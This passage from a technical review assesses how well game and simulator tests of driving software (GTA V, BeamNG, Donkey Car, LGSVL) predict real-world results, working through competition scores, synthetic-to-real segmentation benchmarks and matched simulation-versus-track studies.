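| KSERESNET | ICST | 100% | 0.62 | 78 s |
| ITEP4SDC | SBFT | 14.3% | 0.79 | 55 s |
| Random order | Both | 100% | 0.50 | 146 s |

ITEP4SDC failed to return a test order for 35,659 of 41,600 test suites, and its average score covers only the other 5,941. A developer who used random order whenever it failed would get an average percentage of faults detected (APFD) of about 0.54. The same is true of EagleSemble. RoadFury is the most convincing of the five tools because it scored highest and never failed.

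RoadFury's score may be close to the maximum. The highest possible APFD for *n* roads, *m* of which make the driver fail, is 1 − *m* / (2*n*), because only one failing road can be run first. If the driver failed on about 38% of the roads, as in 2025, a perfect order would score about 0.81.

Scores that high could mean that the tools had already seen the verdicts for some test roads. *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026) describes a tool trained on SensoDat, the same dataset from which the organisers drew the test suites. The organisers kept the suites secret, but the training data could still have included some of the same roads and their verdicts. Neither competition report discusses this possible overlap.

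The competition's task also differs from regression testing. A developer wants to know which roads the new version of the software will fail on, while the tools in this competition predict old test results from other old results. The 2026 organisers also mixed roads from collections with different driver settings and failure rules, and the tools had no information about which settings applied to which road. A tool that does well has learned which road shapes were hard for BeamNG's drivers, but those shapes may or may not be hard for a changed driver.

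### What the failures mean

A single failure shows that a policy can leave its lane on a particular road in the simulator. An engineer can then examine that case, although the policy may not fail again when the run is repeated. The competitions can also show which tool finds more failures, or more varied ones, in a fixed time.

Testers can learn very little about a driver from the number of failures a search finds. In 2024 BeamNG.AI failed on 46% of OptAngle's roads and 14% of CRAG's, with the same speed limit and tolerance. In 2023 Spirale found an average of 0.8 failures of BeamNG.AI per run and CRAG found 43.3, so a developer who had used only Spirale might have thought the driver was nearly faultless. To estimate how often a policy would fail in traffic, testers would need to sample roads in proportion to how often people drive on them, but these searches deliberately favor roads that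 are likely to cause failures.

### Whether anyone would build these roads

The generated roads are very twisty. Roads chosen at random in the 2025 competition had an average curvature of 0.039, or a radius of about 25 metres if the unit is metres. A car taking a bend that tight at 70 km/h would need a sideways acceleration of about 15 m/s², or 1.5 times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. At that speed, a comfortable sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² requires a radius of about 190 metres. A single quarter-circle of that size would nearly fill the competition's map, so the small map makes the tools more likely to produce tight bends.

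Real roads have bends with a 25-metre radius, for example on mountain passes and at junctions, but drivers take them slowly. The check for sharp turns allows much tighter bends. Blattner and colleagues accepted curvatures up to 0.1 per metre, which corresponds to a radius of 10 metres, and noted that they knew of no clear definition of an overly sharp turn.

The failures are still meaningful. The 70 km/h is only a maximum, and BeamNG.AI has the whole road in advance, so if it doesn't slow down enough, its speed planning has a fault. But Gullu and colleagues observed that speed was the main reason cars left the lane, so many of the failures in these competitions may be the same fault, a driver entering a tight bend too fast, even when the diversity measures put them in different cells. The roads are less extreme for DAVE-2, since a 25-metre bend is an ordinary turn at 25 km/h.

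Researchers can make generated roads more realistic by basing them on real ones. *Road Network Variation Based on HD Map Analysis* (2022) measured features of Berlin junctions, such as the curvature of turning lanes, and used them to generate varied road networks for IPG CarMaker, a simulator built for vehicle development. A failure on one of these roads would be better evidence of a real-world problem, although the measurements don't include how much traffic the real roads carry.

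### The drivers and the organisers' answers

Neither driver is much like the software in a car on sale. BeamNG.AI can't misread a lane marking or be dazzled by the sun, two obvious ways a real lane-keeping system can fail. DAVE-2 does use a camera, but it is a small network with a design from 2016, and it only steers. Biagiola and colleagues trained it to copy BeamNG.AI driving in the centre of the lane, and discarded images from when the car had left it. Unlike the networks in the GTA V highway study, DAVE-2 had no examples of recovery to learn from. Some of its failures may come from this gap in its training, and developers would learn little from those about camera-based driving in general.

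The organisers have given reasons for most of these choices. Panichella and colleagues fixed the weather and the road layout for simplicity, and followed earlier research on lane keeping. They chose BeamNG.AI because other researchers had used it, its driving style is easy to adjust, and it needs no training that could distort the comparison. These are good reasons if the aim is a fair contest between tools, but they don't address whether the failures would happen to a real car. The 2026 reports acknowledge the reality gap as a general problem of simulation.

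Plans to make the tests more realistic have moved slowly. In 2023 the organisers hoped to introduce new kinds of driver, such as policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the 2024 edition used the same two drivers. In 2025 they proposed adding obstacles and weather, and in 2026 trees, buildings and environmental factors were still planned for future editions. Using roads copied from real maps and a driver that people already use, such as openpilot, would address more of the criticism than adding trees.

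## Perception models trained on game images and tested on real ones

Most of the driving policies discussed so far ran only inside a game or a simulator. Perception, the part of driving software that locates the road, cars and pedestrians in an image, is easier to test against reality. Researchers can test it on labelled photographs that other groups have already published, without putting a car on a road. Since 2016, several groups have trained perception models on images from Grand Theft Auto V and measured how well they do on photographs of real streets.

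### From drawing commands to labels

For *Playing for Data* (2016), Richter, Vineet and colleagues wanted training images for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road, sidewalk or car. Labelling photographs by hand is slow. It took about 60 minutes per image for CamVid, a small set of street scenes, and 90 minutes for Cityscapes, a larger set photographed from a moving car in 50 European cities.

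Intercepted graphics calls contain the commands that draw a frame, but they don't name the objects in it. The group got from commands to labels like this:

1. Software recorded every 40th frame, along with the meshes (shapes), textures (surface patterns) and shaders (small programs that calculate colours) that the game used to draw it.
2. It condensed the contents of each mesh, texture and shader into a 128-bit key. A lamp post therefore had the same key in every session, even though the game kept it at a different place in memory each time.
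3. It drew the frame again with identifying numbers in place of colours, to record which mesh, texture and shader had produced each pixel.
4. It grouped pixels with the same combination into patches, which almost never straddled two types of object.
5. A person clicked on a patch and chose its class, and the software gave that class to every patch with the same combination in all the images.

The software also looked for regularities, such as a mesh that appeared only in cars, and turned them into 2,295 rules for labelling more patches. As a result, in 98.7% of frames, more than 90% of the area already had a label when the annotator reached it. Labelling all 24,966 frames took 49 hours, or about seven seconds each. At the labelling speed of CamVid or Cityscapes, it would have taken at least 12 years of one person's work.

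The publisher allowed non-commercial use of footage from the game, on conditions that included not giving away the plot.

### What 25,000 game images were worth

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it is

IoU = pixels that both the network and the annotator gave to the class / pixels that either of them gave to it.

Suppose the annotator marks 1,000 pixels of a photograph as sidewalk and the network marks 900, including 700 of the annotator's. Together they marked 1,200 different pixels, so the IoU is 700 / 1,200, or 58%. Mean IoU is the average over all classes. Pedestrians count as much as road in this average, although they cover far fewer pixels.

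Richter and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of game frames and photographs at each step, then finished with a short round of training on photographs alone. They tested it on 233 photographs from the CamVid dataset, whose full training set had 367.

| Share of the 367 real photographs | Game frames | Mean IoU on CamVid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | None | 65.0 |
| 25% | 24,966 | 63.9 |
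| 33% | 24,966 | 65.2 |
| 50% | 24,966 | 66.5 |
| 100% | 24,966 | 68.9 |

A network trained on the game frames and a third of the photographs did as well as one trained on all the photographs alone. The game frames therefore replaced about 245 photographs, or one for roughly every 100 frames. This may underestimate the value of each frame, because every mixed run used all the game frames and fewer might have worked just as well. The same comparison includes a score of 43.6, which appears to be for a network trained on game frames alone. If so, the frames worked well only when combined with photographs.

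The group also tested on KITTI, a set of driving recordings from a German town, using 100 photographs for training and 46 for testing. Adding the game frames raised the mean IoU across 11 classes from 59.0 to 61.6. The rise in pedestrian IoU, from 1.0 to 29.7, is enough to account for the whole improvement. The other ten classes together came out slightly worse, and cyclists fell from 27.9 to 22.6. The 100 training photographs probably contained too few pedestrians to learn from, and the game could supply plenty. This is a real benefit, but not a general improvement in vision, and with 46 test photographs the figures for rare classes are rough.

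### How many game images match a set of photographs

In *Driving in the Matrix* (2016), Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues tried to avoid using any labels from real driving. Their network only had to draw a box around each car, and a program could produce those boxes for the training images without human help.

The game tracks a rough box around each vehicle near the player. The program tightened these boxes using two blocks of graphics memory: the depth buffer, which records each pixel's distance from the camera, and the stencil buffer, which marks the type of object at each pixel. If a truck partly hides a compact car, the two merge into a single shape in the stencil buffer, so the program used depth to separate them. It also added boxes for cars so far away that the game drew them without tracking them. A game mod could pause a scene and save it in up to five kinds of weather.

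The group trained the same network design on 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 game images, and separately on 2,975 photographs from Cityscapes. It tested all four networks on 7,481 KITTI photographs. A box counted as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was at least 70%. The scores below are average precision in percent, which rises as a network finds more cars and draws fewer boxes where there is no car. The hard cars are small or largely hidden.

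| Training images | Easy cars | Moderate cars | Hard cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 from the game | 55.4 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| 2,975 photographs | 62.5 | 42.7 | 35.7 |
| 50,000 from the game | 68.6 | 50.1 | 39.3 |
| 200,000 from the game | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |

A model needs somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 game images to match one trained on photographs. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of images, the number needed is about 18,000 to 28,000, or six to ten game images per photograph. Beyond that, more images helped much less, and the model trained on the largest set did slightly worse on easy cars than the one trained on the middle set. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues suggest that a game image has less training value than a photograph because lighting, colour and texture vary less in the game than in the real world.

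This was an impressive result for 2016, but three details of the comparison favoured the game or blurred the contrast.

The real training photographs came from Cityscapes and the test photographs from KITTI, so neither the networks trained on game images nor those trained on real photographs had trained on KITTI data. This fairly tests how well a network performs on unfamiliar streets. It doesn't show how training on game images would have compared with training on labelled KITTI photographs, which would presumably have been harder to beat.

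The group also derived the Cityscapes boxes from that dataset's coarse outlines of objects. Under a 70% overlap rule, a box that is 17% too narrow and 17% too short counts as a miss, because it covers only 69% of the true box. Some of the photograph-trained network's errors may therefore come from imprecise training boxes.

All the networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The best networks learned to find cars in traffic only from game images, but some of their visual features came from this earlier training on real photographs.

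### Adapting from GTA V to Cityscapes

Johnson-Roberson and colleagues gave their game-trained networks no real street scenes before the test. In practice, developers usually have plenty of photographs from the streets where a car will drive, because photographs are cheap to take and only expensive to label. Domain adaptation uses those unlabelled photographs.

In the standard task, a network trains on the 24,966 labelled frames from *Playing for Data* and on 2,975 Cityscapes photographs without their labels. Researchers score it on 500 other Cityscapes photographs, using 19 classes. The task is still widely used, and *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation for Waste Sorting* (2026) describes it as one of the most prominent benchmarks for moving from synthetic to real images.

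Early scores were poor. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists a mean IoU of 37.1 for a 2017 network design trained on the game frames without adaptation. The network's IoU was only 53.8 for road and 0.1 for trains. A driving policy could hardly steer through a bend using such inaccurate road segmentation. AdaptSeg, a 2018 adaptation method, raised the mean to 42.4.

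Many later methods use self-training, which Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026), in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, explain in some detail. It involves two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student learns from the labelled game frames. The teacher guesses labels for the photographs, and the student also learns from those guesses, but only at pixels where the teacher's confidence exceeds 96.8%. After each step, the program moves the teacher slightly towards the student:

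new teacher = 0.99 × old teacher + 0.01 × student.

Suppose a photograph shows the bend with a wet patch on it. The teacher model has very high confidence in its labels for the dry asphalt, which looks much as it does in the game, but low confidence for the patch. At first, the student model learns only from the dry part. As the student adapts to real asphalt, the teacher's confidence may rise for the wet part too. But the teacher can also be confident and wrong, in which case the student learns the mistake and passes it back to the teacher.

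Cheon and colleagues tried to make more use of the uncertain pixels. They used a general-purpose model, SAM, to divide each photograph into objects. If all the confidently labeled pixels in an object had the same label, they gave the whole object that label. They used a second model, DINOv3, to compute a typical description of each class, and trained the student model to produce descriptions close to the typical one for each class.

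Englert and Dubbelman (2025) changed the network in *VFM-UDA++*. They started from DINOv2, a large model pretrained on a huge, varied collection of unlabelled images. Their score of 79.8 is among the best on the standard task. *Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation* (2025) reports 77.5 for a method that builds on MIC, a 2023 adaptation method.

| Method | Year | Mean IoU on Cityscapes |
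| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 network, game labels only | 2017 | 37.1 |
| AdaptSeg | 2018 | 42.4 |
| DAFormer | 2022 | 68.3 |
| MIC | 2023 | 75.9 |
| Cheon and colleagues | 2026 | 77.4 |
| Englert and Dubbelman, game labels only | 2025 | 71.8 |
| Englert and Dubbelman, with adaptation | 2025 | 79.8 |
| Englert and Dubbelman's network, real labels | 2025 | 85.0 |

The last three rows show that much of the progress did not come from the game. Without adaptation, the newer network scored almost 35 points more than the 2017 network, using labels from the same game. Adaptation then added 8 points, which closed about 60% of the remaining gap to a network trained on real labels. The GTA V frames have not improved since 2016, but newer networks already encode much more about what real things look like before they are trained on the game. Training on the game now serves mainly to teach them which label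 goes with what.

Englert and Dubbelman reached 82.2 by adding two more synthetic datasets and a wider range of unlabelled photographs. Part of the remaining gap may come from disagreement about labels. They found places where the network seemed more accurate than the Cityscapes annotators, such as a motorcycle labelled as a bicycle. A network they trained on real labels from several other datasets, but not from Cityscapes, reached only 83.0.

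These scores are less reassuring for driving than they look. The adapted network has trained on unlabelled photographs from the same dataset as the test photographs, and it does worse on other datasets. The network that scored 79.8 on Cityscapes scored 69.0 on WildDash2, a more varied set of road photographs that it had not trained on. The average also hides large differences between classes. Cheon and colleagues' network has an IoU of 98.1 for road but 61.2 for poles and 55.2 for riders (people on bicycles and motorcycles). A driving policy that depends on such a network would have much less reliable information about cyclists than about the road.

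### Crashes staged in GTA V

Footage of the seconds before a crash is rare, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019), at the Korean university KAIST, used GTA V to make some for *Crash to Not Crash*. They wanted a classifier that could predict from dashcam video whether another vehicle was about to hit the car carrying the camera.

The researchers used a mod to drive the player's car along its lane at constant speed. At random moments, the program started recording in one of two modes, chosen with equal probability. In the normal mode, traffic behaved as usual. In what the researchers called the insane mode, the program picked a nearby vehicle and made it drive out of control. The player's car did nothing to avoid it, so a crash often followed. When one did, the program kept the 20 screenshots from the two seconds before impact. It tilted the virtual camera a little each time to imitate a real dashcam.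 In 72 hours, one computer produced 7,720 accident scenes and 3,661 scenes without an accident.

The real data consisted of 122 accident scenes and 100 ordinary scenes, all cut from 122 YouTube crash videos. Half of each type was used for training and half for testing. The classifier received three frames, taken a tenth of a second apart, with a box around one vehicle. It had to predict whether that vehicle would hit the car carrying the camera within 1.8 seconds.

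#### Why the labels were wrong

The first labels came from the game. If a vehicle hit the player's car, the program marked it as dangerous in all the frames before the crash. But GTA V's drivers follow simple rules and don't behave like people. In one example, a car seems to be keeping safely to its lane and shows no sign that it will cause a crash a moment later. A network trained on many such examples learns to classify cars that are driving normally as dangerous.

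The researchers therefore replaced the game's outcomes with predictions. They read each vehicle's position, heading, speed, acceleration and rate of turn from the game, and assumed that the last two would stay constant. After *T* seconds, a vehicle with heading θ, speed *v*, turn rate ω and acceleration *a* would have

heading θ + ω*T* and speed *v* + *aT*,

and its path follows from adding up its movement along the way. A vehicle now counted as dangerous only if its predicted path crossed that of the player's car.

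Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 15 metres per second in the next lane, with its centre 3.5 metres to the side of the player's. If it isn't turning, its predicted path stays 3.5 metres away and its label becomes "safe", even if it swerved and crashed in the game. If it is turning towards the player at 0.1 radians per second, it will have moved 1.7 metres sideways after 1.5 seconds, leaving 1.8 metres between the two centres. Two cars each 2 metres wide would touch if they were passing each other at that moment, so the label is "dangerous".

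At test time, the group also used a network to redraw each real frame in the style of the game, rather than making game images look real. The classifier judged both the original and the redrawn version, and the program averaged the two answers.

#### What the classifier gained

The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen dangerous vehicle as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

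| Training data and method | AUC on real videos |
| --- | --- |
| Real videos, best of three classifiers | 0.877 |
| Game scenes, original labels | 0.909 |
| Game scenes, adapted images only | 0.910 |
| Game scenes, corrected labels only | 0.915 |
| Game scenes, both | 0.916 |

Correcting the labels helped more than making the game and real images match. Of the classifiers trained on real videos, the simplest did best, using only the size of the box around a vehicle. The two more complex classifiers, only one of which also used the picture, overfitted the small set of real videos. There were enough game scenes to train them properly.

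Kim and colleagues then set every classifier to raise false alarms on 15% of safe samples and counted how many dangerous ones it missed. Between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds before the crash in the video, the game-trained classifier's missed detection rate was at least 18.5% lower than that of the classifiers trained on real videos. The advantage disappeared in the last 0.7 seconds or so, because a car that close fills much of the picture and can be recognized as a danger by its size alone.

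It is unclear whether the 18.5% is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. If a classifier trained on real videos missed half the dangerous vehicles, the game-trained one would miss 41% on the first reading and 31.5% on the second. The test also had only 61 crashes, so each one accounted for more than 1.5 percentage points. A later version, *Predicting vehicle collisions using data collected from video games* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021), reports a reduction of at least 23.2% for the same interval.

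The comparison used 7,720 game crashes but only 61 real ones. The researchers acknowledged this imbalance and said they aimed to show that large, biased data could beat small, unbiased data. The game scenes were biased in that they included no crashes caused by a sudden stop, which are common on real roads. The experiment gives little indication of how the game would compare with several thousand real crash videos. Its false alarm rate of 15% is also too high for a warning system. At ten checks a second, one safe car in view would set off an average of 1.5 false alarms a second unless the system filtered them.

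The game also allowed the group to change one feature of a scene and leave the rest alone. The classifier's estimate of danger rose when they turned only the front wheels of a nearby car towards the camera car, and also when they turned the whole car towards the central line. It would be very hard to find pairs of real videos that differ only in the angle of a car's wheels.

### A larger dataset with no photographs

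Martinez, Sitawarin and colleagues at Princeton (2017) collected far more images than Richter and colleagues or the KAIST group, but tested only inside the game. For *Beyond Grand Theft Auto V for Training, Testing and Enhancing Deep Learning*, they ran a car along GTA V's highways for 40 hours and kept about 483,000 labelled screenshots. They used about 350,000 for training and the rest for validation and testing.

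Their network estimated eight quantities that a simple controller could use to drive: the car's angle to the road, the distances to four lane markings, and the distances to the nearest cars ahead in three lanes. The labels came from a mod. GTA V stores each road as a chain of points with a lane count, and the group used these to calculate where each lane marking should be.

The network was good at angles and lane markings but much worse at distances to other cars. The mean squared error was 0.489 for the distance to the car directly ahead, compared with 0.007 for the angle. These figures seem to be on the network's internal scale, on which true values run from −0.9 to 0.9. If so, the typical error for the car ahead was about 0.7, or almost 40% of the range, which would make it hard to keep a safe distance. The researchers say that the largest errors often came from distant cars whose lane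 was hard to make out, and that errors for nearby cars were arguably small.

Martinez and colleagues call their results encouraging. Their test scenes came from substantially different parts of the game but had the same graphics, lane markings and sunny weather. A network can score much lower when only the source of its training data changes. On Cityscapes, Englert and Dubbelman's network scored 85.0 after training on real labelled photographs but 71.8 after training on game frames alone. Martinez and colleagues planned to investigate the transfer to real roads later. They report that an earlier system, which had learned similar quantities from TORCS, already worked on KITTI images and on a real highway near Princeton.

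The group also listed GTA V's shortcomings. New objects were hard to add, the images had no motion blur, and night images were cleaner than those from a real camera. The group therefore began building its own environment in Unity, a general-purpose game engine. The environment downloaded maps of real places, laid out the roads, and added plain buildings with random heights between 5 and 15 metres.

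Researchers used Unity to roughly rebuild the Florida crash of May 2016, in which a Tesla hit a truck that was turning across the highway. Some people suspected that the colour of the trailer had confused the car's software, and nobody knew exactly how fast the truck had been going. The researchers could repaint the trailer, vary the truck's speed, and view the scene from either driver's seat. The paper shows the reconstruction but reports no test of a driving policy in it. The reconstruction also didn't include Tesla's software, so it could help people think about the crash but couldn't establish its cause.

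### Using the game to rank vision systems

*Playing for Benchmarks* (Richter, Hayder and Koltun, 2017) used GTA V to test vision systems, not only to train them. The researchers published 254,064 labelled frames, recorded over 184 kilometres of driving, riding and walking in the game. By adding instructions to the game's shaders, they could now label frames at video speed, and they could tell individual cars apart by the position data the game used to place each one. The training and test frames came from separate areas of the map and covered day, sunset, rain, snow and night.

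The study had no test set of real images, so the researchers compared rankings to support the claim that scores in the game were meaningful outside it. Two networks for semantic segmentation ranked in the same order on the game frames as on Cityscapes, with a similar gap of about 14 points. Two systems that outline individual objects also kept their order. Four methods for optical flow, which estimates how each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next, ranked in the same order as on KITTI.

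These matching rankings are the closest the early GTA V research comes to measuring predictive validity. They are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Two methods have a one in two chance of being ranked in the same order by luck, and four have a one in 24 chance. One of the segmentation networks was also a much more advanced design than the other, so almost any sensible test would have ranked it first. The scores differed between the two tests. The better network got 69% in the game and more than 80% on Cityscapes, so with a pass mark of 75% it would have failed the first test and passed the second.

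The group also checked how realistic the game images were. The number of object types per image closely matched Cityscapes. Paid participants saw a game frame and a Cityscapes photograph and picked the more realistic one. They chose the photograph 65% of the time after looking for an eighth of a second, and 89% of the time after eight seconds. In the same experiment, the game frames scored higher for realism than four other synthetic datasets.

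### From recognising a bend to driving round it

The tests on CamVid, KITTI, Cityscapes and YouTube videos were all open-loop, meaning that a network's output never affected the next image it saw. They are good evidence that GTA V images contain visual information a network can use on real streets. But the result of testing a driving policy in a game also depends on how the game responds to the policy's actions, and tests on recorded images cannot check whether that response is realistic.

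A driving policy could take a bend safely in the game but slide off a similar bend on a real road if the game's tyres grip better than real ones, even if the perception network found the lane edges perfectly in both. A higher intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely the network's predicted regions match the labelled ones, would not prevent the game result from giving false confidence in the policy.

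Game traffic can mislead a tester in the same way, and the KAIST study provides direct evidence of this. Images from GTA V helped its classifier recognise dangerous cars in real videos, but the game's drivers behaved so differently from people that Kim and colleagues had to overrule the outcomes of their own staged crashes. A closed-loop test among those drivers would use the same kind of outcome to decide whether a policy passed.

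## Tests that run the same driver in simulation and on a physical vehicle

Few researchers have run the same scenarios both in a simulator and with a physical vehicle. Only three studies report enough matched runs to calculate anything useful, and all three used simulators built for driving research. No published study appears to have tested the same driving policy in a commercial game, such as GTA V or BeamNG, and on a physical car, then compared the results. How well results in commercial games predict a physical car's performance is therefore unmeasured, and the closest evidence comes from other simulators.

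### How to score a simulator

A team could run 100 scenarios in a simulator and repeat each one on a test track, using the same driving policy and the same definition of failure.

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The team can calculate how often each kind of verdict is right:

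- Of the 20 alarms, 12 are real, or 60%. The other eight are false alarms.
- Of the 16 real failures, the simulator catches 12, or 75%.
- Of the 80 simulated passes, four hide a real failure, or 5%. These are the cases of false confidence.

The simulator and track results match in 88 of the 100 scenarios, but a program that passed every scenario without simulating anything would match the track in 84. The sample is also small. Four of the 80 scenarios passed in simulation failed on the track, which is compatible with a true failure rate among such scenarios of between about 1% and 12%.

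The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on which scenarios the team chose. Suppose the team tests 1,000 ordinary bends, and the policy would fail only ten of them on the track. If the simulator still catches 75% of real failures and wrongly fails 8 in every 84 good runs, it raises about 102 alarms, of which seven or eight are real. The share of real alarms has dropped from 60% to about 7%, with the same simulator and the same policy.

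A simulator can rank policies correctly but give the wrong failure rates, as in the earlier example of three policies on a bend. This can happen when an error affects every policy equally. If the simulator's tyres grip too little and every car drifts 0.7 metres further from the centre of its lane, more runs fail but the order of the policies stays the same.

Driving policies can rank differently in simulation and on a physical vehicle when a simulation error affects one policy more than another. Unrealistic graphics may have this effect when only one of the policies steers from camera images.

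### A full-size car and a hesitant pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo 3.5, on a full-size car, a 2018 Lincoln MKZ. They recreated part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, in the open-source simulator LGSVL. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops in the road and then walks on.

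A program ran 1,294 simulated versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. About 2% of the runs were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The researchers then chose seven versions to repeat at the real site, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road.

| Simulated verdict | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
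| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The car hit the dummy in one of the unsafe track runs. By the measures above, five of the eight alarms (62.5%) were real, the simulation predicted five of the six real failures (83%), and one of its 15 passes (7%) was a failure on the track. These figures are close to those in the invented example.

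The 83% figure should be treated with great caution. The 23 runs repeat only seven scenarios, and cases the simulator classed as unsafe make up a third of the runs but only 2% of the simulated tests. If one in 15 of the remaining 1,268 or so cases would also fail on the track, the simulator would miss about 85 failures. The 26 or so cases it classed as unsafe would include about 16 real failures, so it would catch only 16% of the total. That estimate is probably much too low, because the one failure it missed came from a case chosen for its closeness to unsafe ones, but 23 runs are too few to show by how much.

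A wide margin in the simulator also did not guarantee a wide margin on the track. In the case that produced the hidden failure, the simulated car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, more than in one of the comfortably safe cases, but the real car came within 1.94 metres on its first track run. In another case, the closest distance was 4.78 metres in the simulator and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres over five track runs.

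*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) reasonably suggests that severe simulated collisions are more likely than minor ones to recur in reality. Fremont and colleagues' results fit this by a small margin. The worse of their two unsafe cases recurred in three of four track runs, and the milder one in two of four.

Such studies are rare partly because they take so much labor. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

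### "Mind the Gap!"

Small cars make many more runs possible. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car with a camera and open-source driving software. It drove at up to 5 km/h on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They copied the track into the Donkey Car's own simulator, which uses the Unity engine, and matched the camera and the steering range.

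The tests covered three neural networks that steer from images: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each network had two versions, one trained on 30 laps of human driving in the simulator and the other on 30 laps on the real track. The two versions share a design but not their learned weights, so a mismatch between their results could come from the training as well as from the simulator. All six versions completed 50 undisturbed laps in the environment they were trained in without leaving the track.

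The researchers then distorted the camera images as the car drove. They used 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. With three networks, that gave 285 matched pairs of one-lap runs. They scored each run from 0 to 15 according to whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early it failed. The scores were identical in 58% of pairs, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%.

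An identical score is a demanding standard. The published counts imply better agreement on whether the car stayed on the track at all:

| | Failed on the physical car | Passed on the physical car | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed in simulation | 181 | 18 | 199 |
| Passed in simulation | 25 | 61 | 86 |

(These figures are approximate, because the paper gives two slightly different totals for simulated passes.)

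About 91% of the failures in simulation also occurred on the physical car, and the simulator caught about 88% of the physical car's failures. Both percentages are high largely because the tests were severe, with 72% of the runs on the physical car ending in failure. Passes in simulation were much less reliable, since about 29% of them were failures on the physical car, nearly six times the rate in the invented example.

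The three networks ranked in the same order in simulation and on the physical car. DAVE-2 passed 40% of the distorted runs in simulation and 31% on the car, Chauffeur 34% and 28%, and Epoch 19% and 24%. But the gap between best and worst was 21 percentage points in simulation and only seven on the car. With three networks, the two orders would also match by chance one time in six.

The mismatches between simulation and the physical car varied with the type of distortion. With changes to brightness, contrast or saturation, the networks passed 18 of 45 runs in simulation but 7 on the car. Blur also did more harm on the car. Lower image resolution did slightly less harm there, with 30 of 45 runs passed in simulation and 35 on the car.

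Deliberate attacks on the network gave the opposite result. The researchers calculated a faint pattern that pushes a network's steering to one side and added it to the camera images. In 36 further pairs, the attack caused 32 failures in simulation and 22 on the physical car. All 22 physical failures also occurred in simulation, and the other ten simulated failures were false alarms. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the variety and noise of real images weaken the pattern.

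They also looked for a way to tell which simulated passes to distrust. They ran each network many times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and treated large differences between its answers as a sign of uncertainty. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the passes on the physical car would have exposed 21 of the 25 hidden failures and skipped 44 runs. Stocco and colleagues estimate that this would save about 13 hours, but at their stated five minutes per run, 44 runs take less than four hours. The method still looks useful, although they set the cut-off using the same runs on which they tested it.

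### One driver in four test settings

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) later removed the main weakness of that comparison by running the same driving software in the Donkey Car simulator and on a physical Donkey Car. They tested an end-to-end DAVE-2 network trained on nearly 180,000 real camera images and a modular policy that found obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it.

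The researchers also used two settings between simulation and reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the physical car drives on a real floor, but its software receives simulated images or depth readings. In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. The comparison took 126 runs, including 16 in an extra experiment on the modular policy. The table gives the number of failed runs among the other 110. A run failed if the car collided with something or left its lane.

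| Policy and course | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
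| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All five failures in the simulator were false alarms, and none of the seven failures on the physical vehicle occurred in simulation. The results agreed only for the three combinations in which neither test produced a failure.

The simulator also ranked the policies in the wrong order. The hard course had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. In simulation, the modular policy passed every run on this course and the end-to-end policy failed every run, so a tester would have chosen the modular one. On the real floor, the modular policy failed half the time and the end-to-end policy never failed.

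The numbers are small, and repeated runs of one course are not independent scenarios. The end-to-end policy was also trained only on real images, not on graphics like the simulator's. Still, testers of software meant for real cars face the same mismatch whenever they connect a policy trained on real images to a game.

### The missing test of a commercial game

In *TADPO*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) came closest to a matched test of a commercial game, BeamNG. They trained an off-road policy in BeamNG.tech and used it, without further training, to drive a two-ton vehicle called the Sabercat. The vehicle completed an 800-metre course near Pittsburgh. On a 120-metre course with traffic barrels, it covered an average of 71% of the distance over 12 runs.

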